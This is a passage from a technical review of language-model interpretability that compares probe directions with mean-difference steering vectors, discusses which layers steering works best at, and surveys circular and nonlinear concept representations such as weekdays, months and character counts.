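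We recover the pattern by computing the covariance between each measurement and the filter's output, which is the same as multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the measurements. A measurement that only cancels noise then gets a value of zero (see the brain-scan study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*). *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this conversion to identify which brain regions contribute to a decoded signal.

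In the earlier two-coordinate example of the Fisher discriminant, the discriminant (0.5, 4) is the filter and the mean difference (2, 1) is the pattern. Multiplying each coordinate of the filter by its within-class variance, 4 and 0.25 respectively, gives the pattern (4·0.5, 0.25·4) = (2, 1). Using the covariance over both classes together changes only the length of the result.

Suppose we want to raise the probe's score by 5, the gap between the two class averages. We can add either the mean difference, (2, 1), or the vector (0.15, 1.23), which points along the filter and is a little more than half as long. The shorter vector raises the first coordinate by only 0.15, whereas that coordinate rises by 2 when ordinary text contains the concept. If a later layer relies on the first coordinate, the shorter vector will hardly affect that layer.

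The mean difference is a reasonable first guess for steering, because any layer that uses the concept in ordinary text has to respond to the change the concept ordinarily causes. But a later layer could apply the same filter as the probe, in which case the probe's direction would be more efficient for steering. Only an experiment can show which case is closer to what a real model does.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

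Sadeghi and Becker ran such an experiment in November 2026. They used the directions w_λ = (S + λI)⁻¹Δμ as probes and also steered the same three models (LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma) with them at a depth of about 0.44. They tried 13 values of λ and the mean difference Δμ, which the directions approach as λ grows.

For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer to a question and the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words.

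A direction could do well on these measures just by disturbing the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same side effect K, the average change in the model's next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences:

K = average over sentences of Σ_v p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p(v)]

Here p₀(v) and p(v) are the probabilities of word v without and with steering. K is zero if steering leaves the predictions unchanged. Matching K doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task itself, but it gives a fairer comparison than matching vector lengths.

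The directions worked best as probes when λ was near the average within-class variance, τ. For both concepts in all three models, they worked best as steering vectors when λ was between 10τ and 316τ, where they are closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference.

They repeated the comparison at ten depths, which gave 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. In each one they identified the range of directions within one standard error of the best, once for probing and once for steering. The steering range lay further toward the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations, and in 55 of them the two ranges didn't overlap. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the 60 combinations amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests, but the result is consistent across depths, so it probably doesn't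 depend on the choice of layer.

The filter-and-pattern argument also predicts roughly how much weaker the probe directions should be. If only the part of the push along Δμ matters, the relative effect of a direction is

effect(w_λ) / effect(Δμ) ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) · cos(w_λ, Δμ)

where a_λ and a_Δμ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the allowed side effect. The directions at the probing end of the range had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and they could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong before reaching the limit. In LLaMA, the formula predicted relative effects on truthfulness of 0.38 at τ, 0.74 at 10τ and 0.96 at 100τ. The measured values were 0.21, 0.74 and 1.00. Over all directions, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00.

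The prediction was less accurate for sentiment, where intermediate directions steered better than predicted. The λ that worked best on one half of the test data had a 27 to 56% larger effect on the other half than the mean difference did. Most of this advantage came from a mismatch between texts, because the probe had read up to 120 words of each review while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. This change also made the directions at λ = τ much worse for steering, reducing their effect from 76 to 100% of the mean difference's effect to 22 to 54%.

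With matched texts, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference for truthfulness in Gemma by 87%, but mainly because the mean difference had lost about two-thirds of its effect. The best value of λ for steering therefore depends on details of the set-up. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing when the texts were matched. The same was true when the activation was rotated toward the direction instead of having the direction added to it, in the four combinations where the rotation had a large enough effect to compare.

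The choice of direction also matters more for some concepts than for others. Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction for questions to which the model had no correct answer, and steered toward it to make the model say "I don't know". In LLaMA, steering along the mean difference turned 44% of uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know", compared with 32% for the best probe direction. In Qwen and Gemma, the two directions worked about equally well.

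These results are strong evidence against reusing a probe's direction for steering without testing it. But they cover only three models of moderate size, and a wider gap between the likelihoods of true and false answers doesn't necessarily change which answer the model gives.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

The difference between filters and patterns also matters when a researcher wants to use a direction from one model in another. The two models have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker connected them with linear maps, fitted on 12,800 texts that had nothing to do with the concepts:

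h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b_AB, h_A ≈ M_BA h_B + b_BA

A steering vector is a change in the activation, so the forward map carries it from model A to model B. A probe computes a score from an activation, so we first have to translate B's activation into A's coordinates and then apply A's probe. This gives different rules for the two:

steering: δ_B = M_AB δ_A

probing: w_B = M_BAᵀ w_A

For example, suppose B's activations are A's with the first coordinate doubled and the second halved. The mean difference (2, 1) becomes (4, 0.5), and the filter (0.5, 4) becomes (0.25, 8), which is the correct filter for B and has the same AUROC of 0.94. If we transformed the filter as we would a steering vector, we would get (1, 2) and an AUROC of only 0.81.

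Sadeghi and Becker carried directions from each of the three models to each of the other two, for both concepts, which gave 12 cases. The carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The carried mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean differences. In 11 of the 12 cases, this share was smaller than the share the probe kept.

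The evidence is weak that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. AUROC can't exceed 1, so differences between good probes look small. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation d′ instead, the probes kept 65 to 79% of it, and their advantage over steering held in only nine of the 12 cases. By the criteria they had set in advance, nine of the 12 were inconclusive. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect may be due to the maps rather than the models. All 12 cases came from only three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many of them.

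### The best layers for emotions in three multimodal models

A direction also has to go into a particular layer. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested the usual practice of choosing the layer where a probe is most accurate. They used three models that process text, sound and images, and computed directions for emotions from mean differences. To measure steering, they had the model write up to 80 tokens and used a separate classifier to estimate how likely the text was to express the intended emotion. These were the best layers, with their depths in brackets:

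| Model | Best for probing | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

The best depths for steering lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of the way through the network, almost exactly the range of the late middle layers, while the best depths for probing are spread over most of the network. In Qwen, adding the "joy" vector at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.549, while adding it at layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of steering in the right place as about 26 times as large, but this figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one.

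In a comparison of single layers, the effect was 0.152 at layer 18 (95% confidence interval −0.004 to 0.313) and 0.021 at layer 27 (−0.078 to 0.128). The intervals overlap, and both include zero. The roughly sevenfold ratio between the effects means little because the smaller one can't be distinguished from zero.

Wang and colleagues also steered at each of Qwen's 28 layers separately, using three emotions and 16,800 generated texts. This is better evidence because each test changes only one layer. The effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (0.194), layer 17 for anger (0.079), and layer 20 for sadness (0.040). It was near zero in the first six and last three layers. This supports a middle-to-late peak for joy in this model, but the effects for anger and sadness are small, and sadness had another peak at layer 5 at a lower steering strength.

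The gap between reading and steering may be smaller than the distance between their best layers suggests. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its maximum accuracy at layer 20, the best layer for steering. Choosing the earliest layer with nearly the best accuracy would have worked well. Across the 28 layers, probe accuracy and steering effect had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.45, depending on steering strength, so accuracy was somewhat informative about where to steer. Wang and colleagues also trained the probes on sounds and images and tested them on text, which is an unusual task. Probes trained on text might peak at a different layer.

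The evidence for a common range of depths comes mainly from two models, because the third, MiniCPM, is a weak case. When Wang and colleagues steered it toward joy at four layers at once, the effect was 0.022, with an interval that included zero. If steering barely works in a model, its "best" layer may be due to chance.

To explain the range, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen and found that the word for the emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23. They suggest that steering works best once the emotion is well represented but before the output words are fixed. Their formula for this multiplies the probe's accuracy above one threshold by the number of remaining layers above another. It gave the right layer for Qwen but was off by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM. Because they fitted two thresholds per model to predict one peak, the correct result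 for Qwen is weak evidence for the formula, and the error for MiniCPM counts more heavily against it.

### One-word answers and the end of the network

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that steering works much later in the network for factual answers. Billa used prompts with a single correct next token, such as "2 + 5 =" or "Paris is the capital of", and recorded how often the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer. This score and two other measurements form what Billa calls the linear accessibility profile.

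In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the logit-lens score was zero for all five kinds of question through layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering with the mean difference worked best at layers 22 to 24. On the prompt "Big Ben is located in", steering from London toward Paris at layer 22 made the model continue with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding the vector for the middle layer, 13, didn't change the output.

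Billa also tested 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", in five models. The highest logit-lens score for a pair predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from pairs whose score and steering effect are both close to zero. Among pairs with a score above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. We should also expect some correlation because both measurements use the same token and unembedding matrix. If the steering vector has a large dot product with the row for "Paris", adding it near the output has to raise the score of "Paris".

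Exceptions help confirm this explanation. For "odd" and "even" in Gemma, the logit lens had a moderate score of 0.27, but steering had almost no effect. When Billa multiplied the steering vector by the unembedding matrix, more than 13,000 other tokens ranked above the intended answer. For continents, where steering worked well, the intended answer ranked third.

A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including those where steering did nothing. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the probe's best layer raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. But the probe's high accuracy may not show that it detected much, because it may have had to distinguish the same groups of prompts that Billa used for steering, which were very unequal in size. For sequences, 10 prompts had the answer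 "November" and 423 had other answers, so always guessing "other" would be 98% accurate. Across the five kinds of question, always guessing the larger group would be 88 to 99% accurate.

### Whether the early information is nonlinear

To detect information that the logit lens misses, Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct each activation before applying the unembedding matrix. With this correction, the score for sequences exceeded 0.5 at layer 1, while the plain logit lens didn't reach 0.1 until layer 19. Billa concludes that the model encodes the answers nonlinearly in the layers between, and that this is why mean-difference steering fails there.

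A low logit-lens score only means that the information doesn't line up with the unembedding matrix, so "nonlinear encoding" is probably the wrong name for much of this. Suppose a layer stores "France" along (0, 1) and "Spain" along (1, 0), and the unembedding matrix has them the other way round. The logit lens gets every answer wrong, even though the encoding is linear and swapping the coordinates would correct the answers.

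The fair comparison is between a trained linear correction and a trained nonlinear one. The tuned lens is a linear correction, though it is trained to match the model's predictions in general rather than to answer these particular questions. It raised the score for geography at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70, so a large share of the information that the logit lens missed there was linear. In other cases, the score rose only two to five layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. The information it still missed could be nonlinear, or could require a linear correction trained on the task.

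The nonlinear network may also have learned the answers itself. It was 100% accurate on the geography questions, compared with 60% for Gemma's own answers, and 90% accurate on arithmetic, compared with 66%. A network trained on the correct answers can learn to map "Japan" to "Asia" even if the layer represents only the word "Japan". Its success at layer 1 is therefore weak evidence that the model has already worked out the answer in any form. It is safer to say that these activations contain enough information to determine the answer but don't yet point toward the word for it.

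### When later layers cancel a push

Even if steering changes the activation at the chosen layer, the change may not last. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes at layer 9 of 32 predicted these ratings well, but adding a probe's direction at that layer alone didn't change the ratings.

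To find out what had happened, Bigelow and colleagues applied probes at later layers. The push toward happiness was clearly visible at the steered layer but vanished within a few layers. When they added probe directions at seven layers in a row, the effect lasted to the output. Steering with the mean difference worked even at a single layer. They interpret the disappearance as self-repair, in which later layers correct an unusual activation.

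The results also fit a simpler explanation. Adding a probe's direction necessarily raises that probe's reading. If the direction is a filter rather than a pattern, later layers may not respond to it, and probes at those layers, which use other directions, will show no effect. The added vector would still be in the residual stream. Measuring the projection onto that vector at later layers would distinguish the two explanations. The projection would shrink if later layers cancelled the vector and stay about the same if they did not respond to it.

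A steering failure at one layer doesn't show that the layer is wrong for steering, because a different direction may work there. The mean difference changed the ratings of other emotions less than the probe directions did, but its largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller.

### One word or a whole answer

Steering may work best at a late layer for factual answers and at an earlier layer for emotions because the two tasks need different things from the remaining layers. Changing "London" to "Paris" only requires raising the score of one word at one position. Near the output, the difference between the activations for prompts about the two cities points toward the words themselves. In the middle of the network, the model may not yet have retrieved the city, and later layers can still get "London" from "Big Ben".

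Making a whole answer joyful requires different words at different positions. The last layer is poorly suited to this because a vector added after the last block goes straight to the unembedding matrix. Apart from the final rescaling, it changes a given word's score by the same amount at every position. This may be why steering had so little effect at layer 27 in Qwen, which is the last block. A vector added at layer 18 passes through nine more blocks, which can turn it into words that suit the sentence.

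A model must also do further processing to notice an added concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In another test, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model was more likely to accept the word as intended if the matching concept had been added beforehand, and this effect was strongest at an earlier layer. The best layer can therefore differ between tasks even with the same model and kind of vector.

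The number of words only partly explains the difference. Sadeghi and Becker measured sentiment at a single next word and found clear effects at a depth of 0.44. Their measure counted many positive and negative words together, so steering didn't have to favour any particular one. They also used log-odds, while Billa used the change in probability. If steering raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, the log-odds rise by 2.3 but the probability by only 0.0009. Some of the middle layers where Billa found no effect might therefore show one on a log-odds scale.

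The studies also used different models, concepts and steering strengths, so we can't yet tell how much of the difference in depth is due to the task. A direct test would steer one model toward joy at each layer in turn and measure both the log-odds of "joyful" after a fixed prompt and the tone of a full paragraph. If the task explains the difference, steering near the output should change the log-odds most, while steering in the late middle layers should change the paragraph's tone most.

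## Concepts that do not fit on a single line

Sadness fits naturally along a line because a text can be more or less sad, but the months don't, because December is as close to January as it is to November. Saying that a model represents the months "linearly" could mean that linear probes can read the month, that the month takes up only one dimension, or that the model uses only linear operations to compute with it. For the months, the evidence supports only the first.

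### Why a circle needs two directions

Suppose a model places month m, counting from January as 1, on a circle:

h(m) = (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

If month m is at angle 2πm/12 on a unit circle, December is at (1, 0), March at (0, 1), June at (−1, 0) and September at (0, −1). One linear probe can read the first coordinate and another the second, and together they identify every month. But no single direction puts the months in order, because the projection on a direction at angle φ is cos(2πm/12 − φ), which rises for half the year and falls for the other half. On the first coordinate, for example, March and September both have the value 0.

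Steering has the same problem. Adding (−1, 1) turns December into March, but adding it to June gives (−2, 1), which points closest to May instead of September. To move every month forward by three, we have to rotate the circle by 90 degrees. Rotation by a fixed angle is a linear operation. But if the number of months to add is itself an input, the model needs something like

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

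which multiplies one input by the other, and no linear function can do that.

### Weekdays and months in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such circles in real models. A plane could contain two unrelated concepts, one per axis, so they count a representation as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude would split into independent parts, but the coordinates of a point on a circle would not, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

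"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2 and ranked 1,000 groups by how hard they were to split. The weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th, and all three formed circles in calendar order. The paper found few other interpretable groups, so circles may be uncommon, or the method may miss other shapes.

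To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted two linear probes to the cosine and sine of the day's position on the circle. They then set the activation at the day's token to its average over all prompts, except in the plane of the circle, where they inserted the position of a different day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions throughout the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the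 angle. The models therefore get the day from the circle, but the experiment doesn't show how they add two days to it.

### Adding months as ordinary numbers

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition instead of rotating the circle. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token in layer 18 of 32, a depth of 0.56.

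Feucht and colleagues identified small subspaces that carry the result and copied their contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Copying from the August question into an ordinary sum made it output 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from month questions into sums worked in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, gave different numbers, so at this layer the model has not yet converted the sum to a month. At the last token, a circle of months could be reliably detected only from layers 22 to 25 onward.

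The model adds using circles that follow the decimal system rather than the calendar. It represents a number by its angle on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 14 is in the same place as 4. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. In month, weekday and hour questions, about 17 of the 28 multiply a value that depends on the starting point by a value that depends on the number to add. The computation is therefore nonlinear, even though linear probes can read both its inputs and its result.

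These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day at its own token in earlier layers. The model could read "August" from the circle of months, turn it into 8, and add. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, and they didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February.

### A continuous ring or seven points

If the weekdays form a ring, a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent a time such as late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very late on Monday" shifted the activation toward Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. As the activation moved along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed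 through Tuesday and Wednesday. When the activation moved in a straight line between the two days, it cut across the inside of the ring, and the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

Distances along the curve also matched differences between the model's outputs better than straight-line distances did. The correlations were 0.99 versus 0.89 for weekdays, and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages, which lie on an open curve. So adding a fixed vector can be a poor way to move between values, even for a quantity with a clear order.

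However, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved the activation around the ring at layer 2 of the same model, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They attribute the smoother result at layer 28 to that layer's closeness to the output, where small changes in the activation translate almost directly into small changes in the scores.

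The time of day shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as the time of day did. Gupta and colleagues also had the model complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" with an hour. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a time-of-day direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

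Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't fill the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation usually stayed in line with one of the two days but moved toward the centre, by 21 to 27% when the days were equally likely. The angle represents the day, and the distance from the centre partly represents how certain the day is. This is good evidence against a continuous ring of time, but weekdays are a discrete concept, so it is weaker evidence about concepts like colour or age.

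### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains. A linear probe after the first layer predicts this count with an R² of 0.985.

The model's average activations, one for each count from 1 to 150, formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance.

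A toy curve shows how a linear probe can succeed anyway and why the extra dimensions are useful:

h(n) = (n/100, cos(2πn/20), sin(2πn/20))

The first coordinate gives the count exactly, so a linear probe can read it. But counts of 40 and 45 differ by only 0.05 on that coordinate, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable. With all three coordinates, they are 1.41 apart. The other two coordinates repeat every 20 characters, so they are the same at 40 and 60, but the first still differs by 0.2. The researchers argue that such a curve is a good compromise, because a single dimension separates nearby counts too poorly and 150 perpendicular dimensions would take up too much space.

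The model uses this curve to decide where to break lines. Replacing the activation's position in the six-dimensional subspace with the position for another count changed where the model broke the line. Removing the subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Some attention heads detect the end of a line by rotating the curve for the current count to align with a similar curve for the line width. The dot product between points on the two curves is then large when the count and the width differ by a certain amount.

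The last step is linear again because the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. A probe on the final decision would therefore reveal nothing about the curves the model uses to reach it.

Some ordered quantities do not form such a neat curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied how three open models represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size. They found similar curves when a token's identity was enough to determine the quantity. The shapes were higher-dimensional or incoherent when the task required combining information from several positions or extracting meaning.

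### Maps and dates

Some continuous quantities are easy to read with ordinary linear probes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and works through Llama-2 models and trained probes to predict coordinates or dates. In the 70-billion-parameter model, these were the R² values on new names at a depth of 0.6:

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
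|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes did hardly any better than the linear ones, so a linear probe could recover almost all the information they could. Accuracy rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off.

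Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map could come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model represents only which country a city is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe can then weight each direction by that country's approximate latitude, such as 60 for Norway and 0 for Kenya, and place every city at roughly its country's latitude.

To test whether a language model represents geography as a whole or only separate countries, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. If the model represented only separate countries, the probe could not place a country missing from that data. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The probe tended to place the new countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence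 that the model has its own representation of geography, since representing larger regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

The model may have such a map without using it. The evidence that it uses what it represents is better for dates. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers fixed the output of one neuron that tracks release dates and asked for the decade of a famous song, film and book. Changing the neuron's value changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

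To test how a model uses information about places, researchers set two location-sensitive neurons to zero and listed the ten contexts where each change hurt prediction most. For one neuron, several of these were phrases like "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word should be "Europe". But knowing that a city is in Europe doesn't require coordinates. A more informative test would shift the representation of one of two cities along the latitude direction and ask the model which city is further north.

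### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no natural opposite in the way that "male" has "female". "Mammal", for example, belongs to a category that also includes "bird", "reptile" and "fish". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended their earlier theory to such cases by giving each concept its own vector. They proved that, under certain conditions, the vectors for k members of a category are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

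For hierarchies, they predict that the step from a general category to a narrower one is perpendicular to the general one:

(v_mammal − v_animal) · v_animal = 0

where the dot stands for their causal inner product. Adding the "animal" vector should then make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. They report that 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, fit these predictions in the Gemma model.

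The forum posts *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* object that these shapes appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Any four points that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron, and in thousands of dimensions four points almost never lie in a plane.

The perpendicular steps can be automatic too. If a is the average of 100 mutually perpendicular word vectors of length 1, and b is the average of any 20 of them, then a · a and b · a both equal 1/100, so (b − a) · a = 0. With simple averages, a nonsense category inside a larger one would therefore pass the test just as well as mammals inside animals.

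More specific predictions are less likely to hold by chance. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds that languages of the same family form simplex-like shapes in three open models, with more similar languages closer together. Random vectors would not reproduce those distances. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical pattern to which words appear together in text. But the theory behind these shapes, like the earlier theory, covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues note.

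### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

Circles and simplices still have their own subspaces, which linear probes can read. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that lacks such subspaces. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and store everything in a single vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs and encode its position as the magnitude along that direction.

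We can see why this is nonlinear with two symbols, +1 and −1, and two positions with sizes 1 and 0.1. The four possible sequences give these sums:

| Sequence | Stored value |
|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1.1 |
| −1, +1 | −0.9 |
| +1, −1 | 0.9 |
| +1, +1 | 1.1 |

The second symbol alternates between its two possible values as the stored value increases, so no single threshold can separate them. To read the second symbol, the network has to identify the first, subtract its contribution, and use what remains.

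Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses by replacing one or more symbols in the stored vector and checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence. These were the success rates:

| Size of the vector | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | Onion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
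| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The linear methods failed completely in the two smallest networks, even though those networks could repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly. Larger networks had enough room to store each position in a separate subspace, and they did so. The onion method also worked on the larger networks, so its success doesn't by itself show that a network uses an onion code.

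Csordás and colleagues suspect that large transformers could develop similar codes, because they must fit a huge number of concepts into a limited space, but didn't test any. Lee and colleagues still list this code only for recurrent networks in their September 2026 survey. The exceptions they list for transformers are mostly circles and spirals, such as a spiral for the numbers in two-digit sums. The weekday activations that shrink when the day is uncertain also carry information in their length, but they don't store several symbols in layers along one direction.

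### Which version of the hypothesis survives

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that models represent all features as directions. If a direction means a single dimension, the weekdays and the character counts are counterexamples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a version that also requires the directions to be universal and cleanly separated "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version requires only some features to be directions, so the counterexamples do not contradict it.

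According to Csordás and colleagues, Chris Olah of Anthropic defended an intermediate version of the hypothesis in 2024, arguing that the important part is that features are directions, not that each has only one dimension. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of parts that each lie in a small subspace, and that these subspaces are nearly perpendicular. They consider their circles linear in this sense. The curve for character counts and the two truth directions described earlier also fit this version.

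This version can still be false, as it is for an onion code, where the second symbol has no subspace of its own. But the claim is only meaningful if the subspaces are small, because every set of activations lies in the whole space, which is itself a subspace.

Researchers now use the one-dimensional version mainly as a working assumption. Lee and colleagues list more than 30 papers that rely on the hypothesis to justify linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) responds to the concern that linear codes can't hold enough concepts. It proves that the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the model both represents and reads every feature linearly. The proof shows that a model could work this way, but researchers still have to test whether a particular concept has a single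 direction.

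## How the prediction objective and gradient descent favour directions

Language models are trained only to predict the next token, and many different arrangements of activations could produce the same predictions. One family of explanations for why concepts still end up as directions starts from the model's last step, which takes the dot product of the final activation with one vector per token. This makes the log-odds between any two tokens linear in the final activation. Under some conditions, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce prediction error, then aligns the vector differences between pairs of words that differ in the same way.

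### Log-odds in the final activation

In the softmax formula, the probability of token i is exp(w_i · h) / Z, where h is the final activation, w_i is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, and Z is a sum over the whole vocabulary. If we divide the probabilities of two tokens, Z cancels:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(w_i · h) / exp(w_j · h)

log [P(i) / P(j)] = (w_i − w_j) · h

The difference between any two rows is therefore a perfect linear probe for the log-odds between those two tokens, even in an untrained model. This does not explain why many pairs of words should share one direction.

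Suppose that in every context the odds of "queen" over "king" equal the odds of "woman" over "man", because both depend only on what the context implies about gender. Subtracting one log-odds equation from the other gives

[(w_queen − w_king) − (w_woman − w_man)] · h = 0

for every final activation h. If these activations span the whole space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so the two differences must be the same vector.

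For example, suppose the final activation is (1, 0) in one context and (1, 1) in another, and the log-odds of the female word over the male word are 1 and −2 respectively for both pairs. Only the difference vector (1, −3) fits both contexts, so both pairs must have it. With the first context alone, the second coordinate would be free, and the differences could be (1, −3) for one pair and (1, 5) for the other. If the log-odds of "woman" over "man" were always twice those of "queen" over "king", the difference for "woman" and "man" would be (2, −6), which is parallel to (1, −3) but twice as long.

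The converse also holds. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove that two difference vectors are parallel, within the part of the space that affects predictions, exactly when the corresponding log-odds are proportional in every context. Real text can't meet this condition perfectly. In a book about chess, the odds of "queen" over "king" depend on the position on the board, which doesn't affect the odds of "woman" over "man". We should therefore expect the difference vectors to be only roughly parallel.

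### Text with hidden concepts

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study simplified text in which such regular odds can arise. Each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as whether someone is royal and whether they are female. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probability of each next token depends only on the concepts the context fixes. The model learns one vector for each context and one for each token, and the softmax of their dot products has to match these probabilities.

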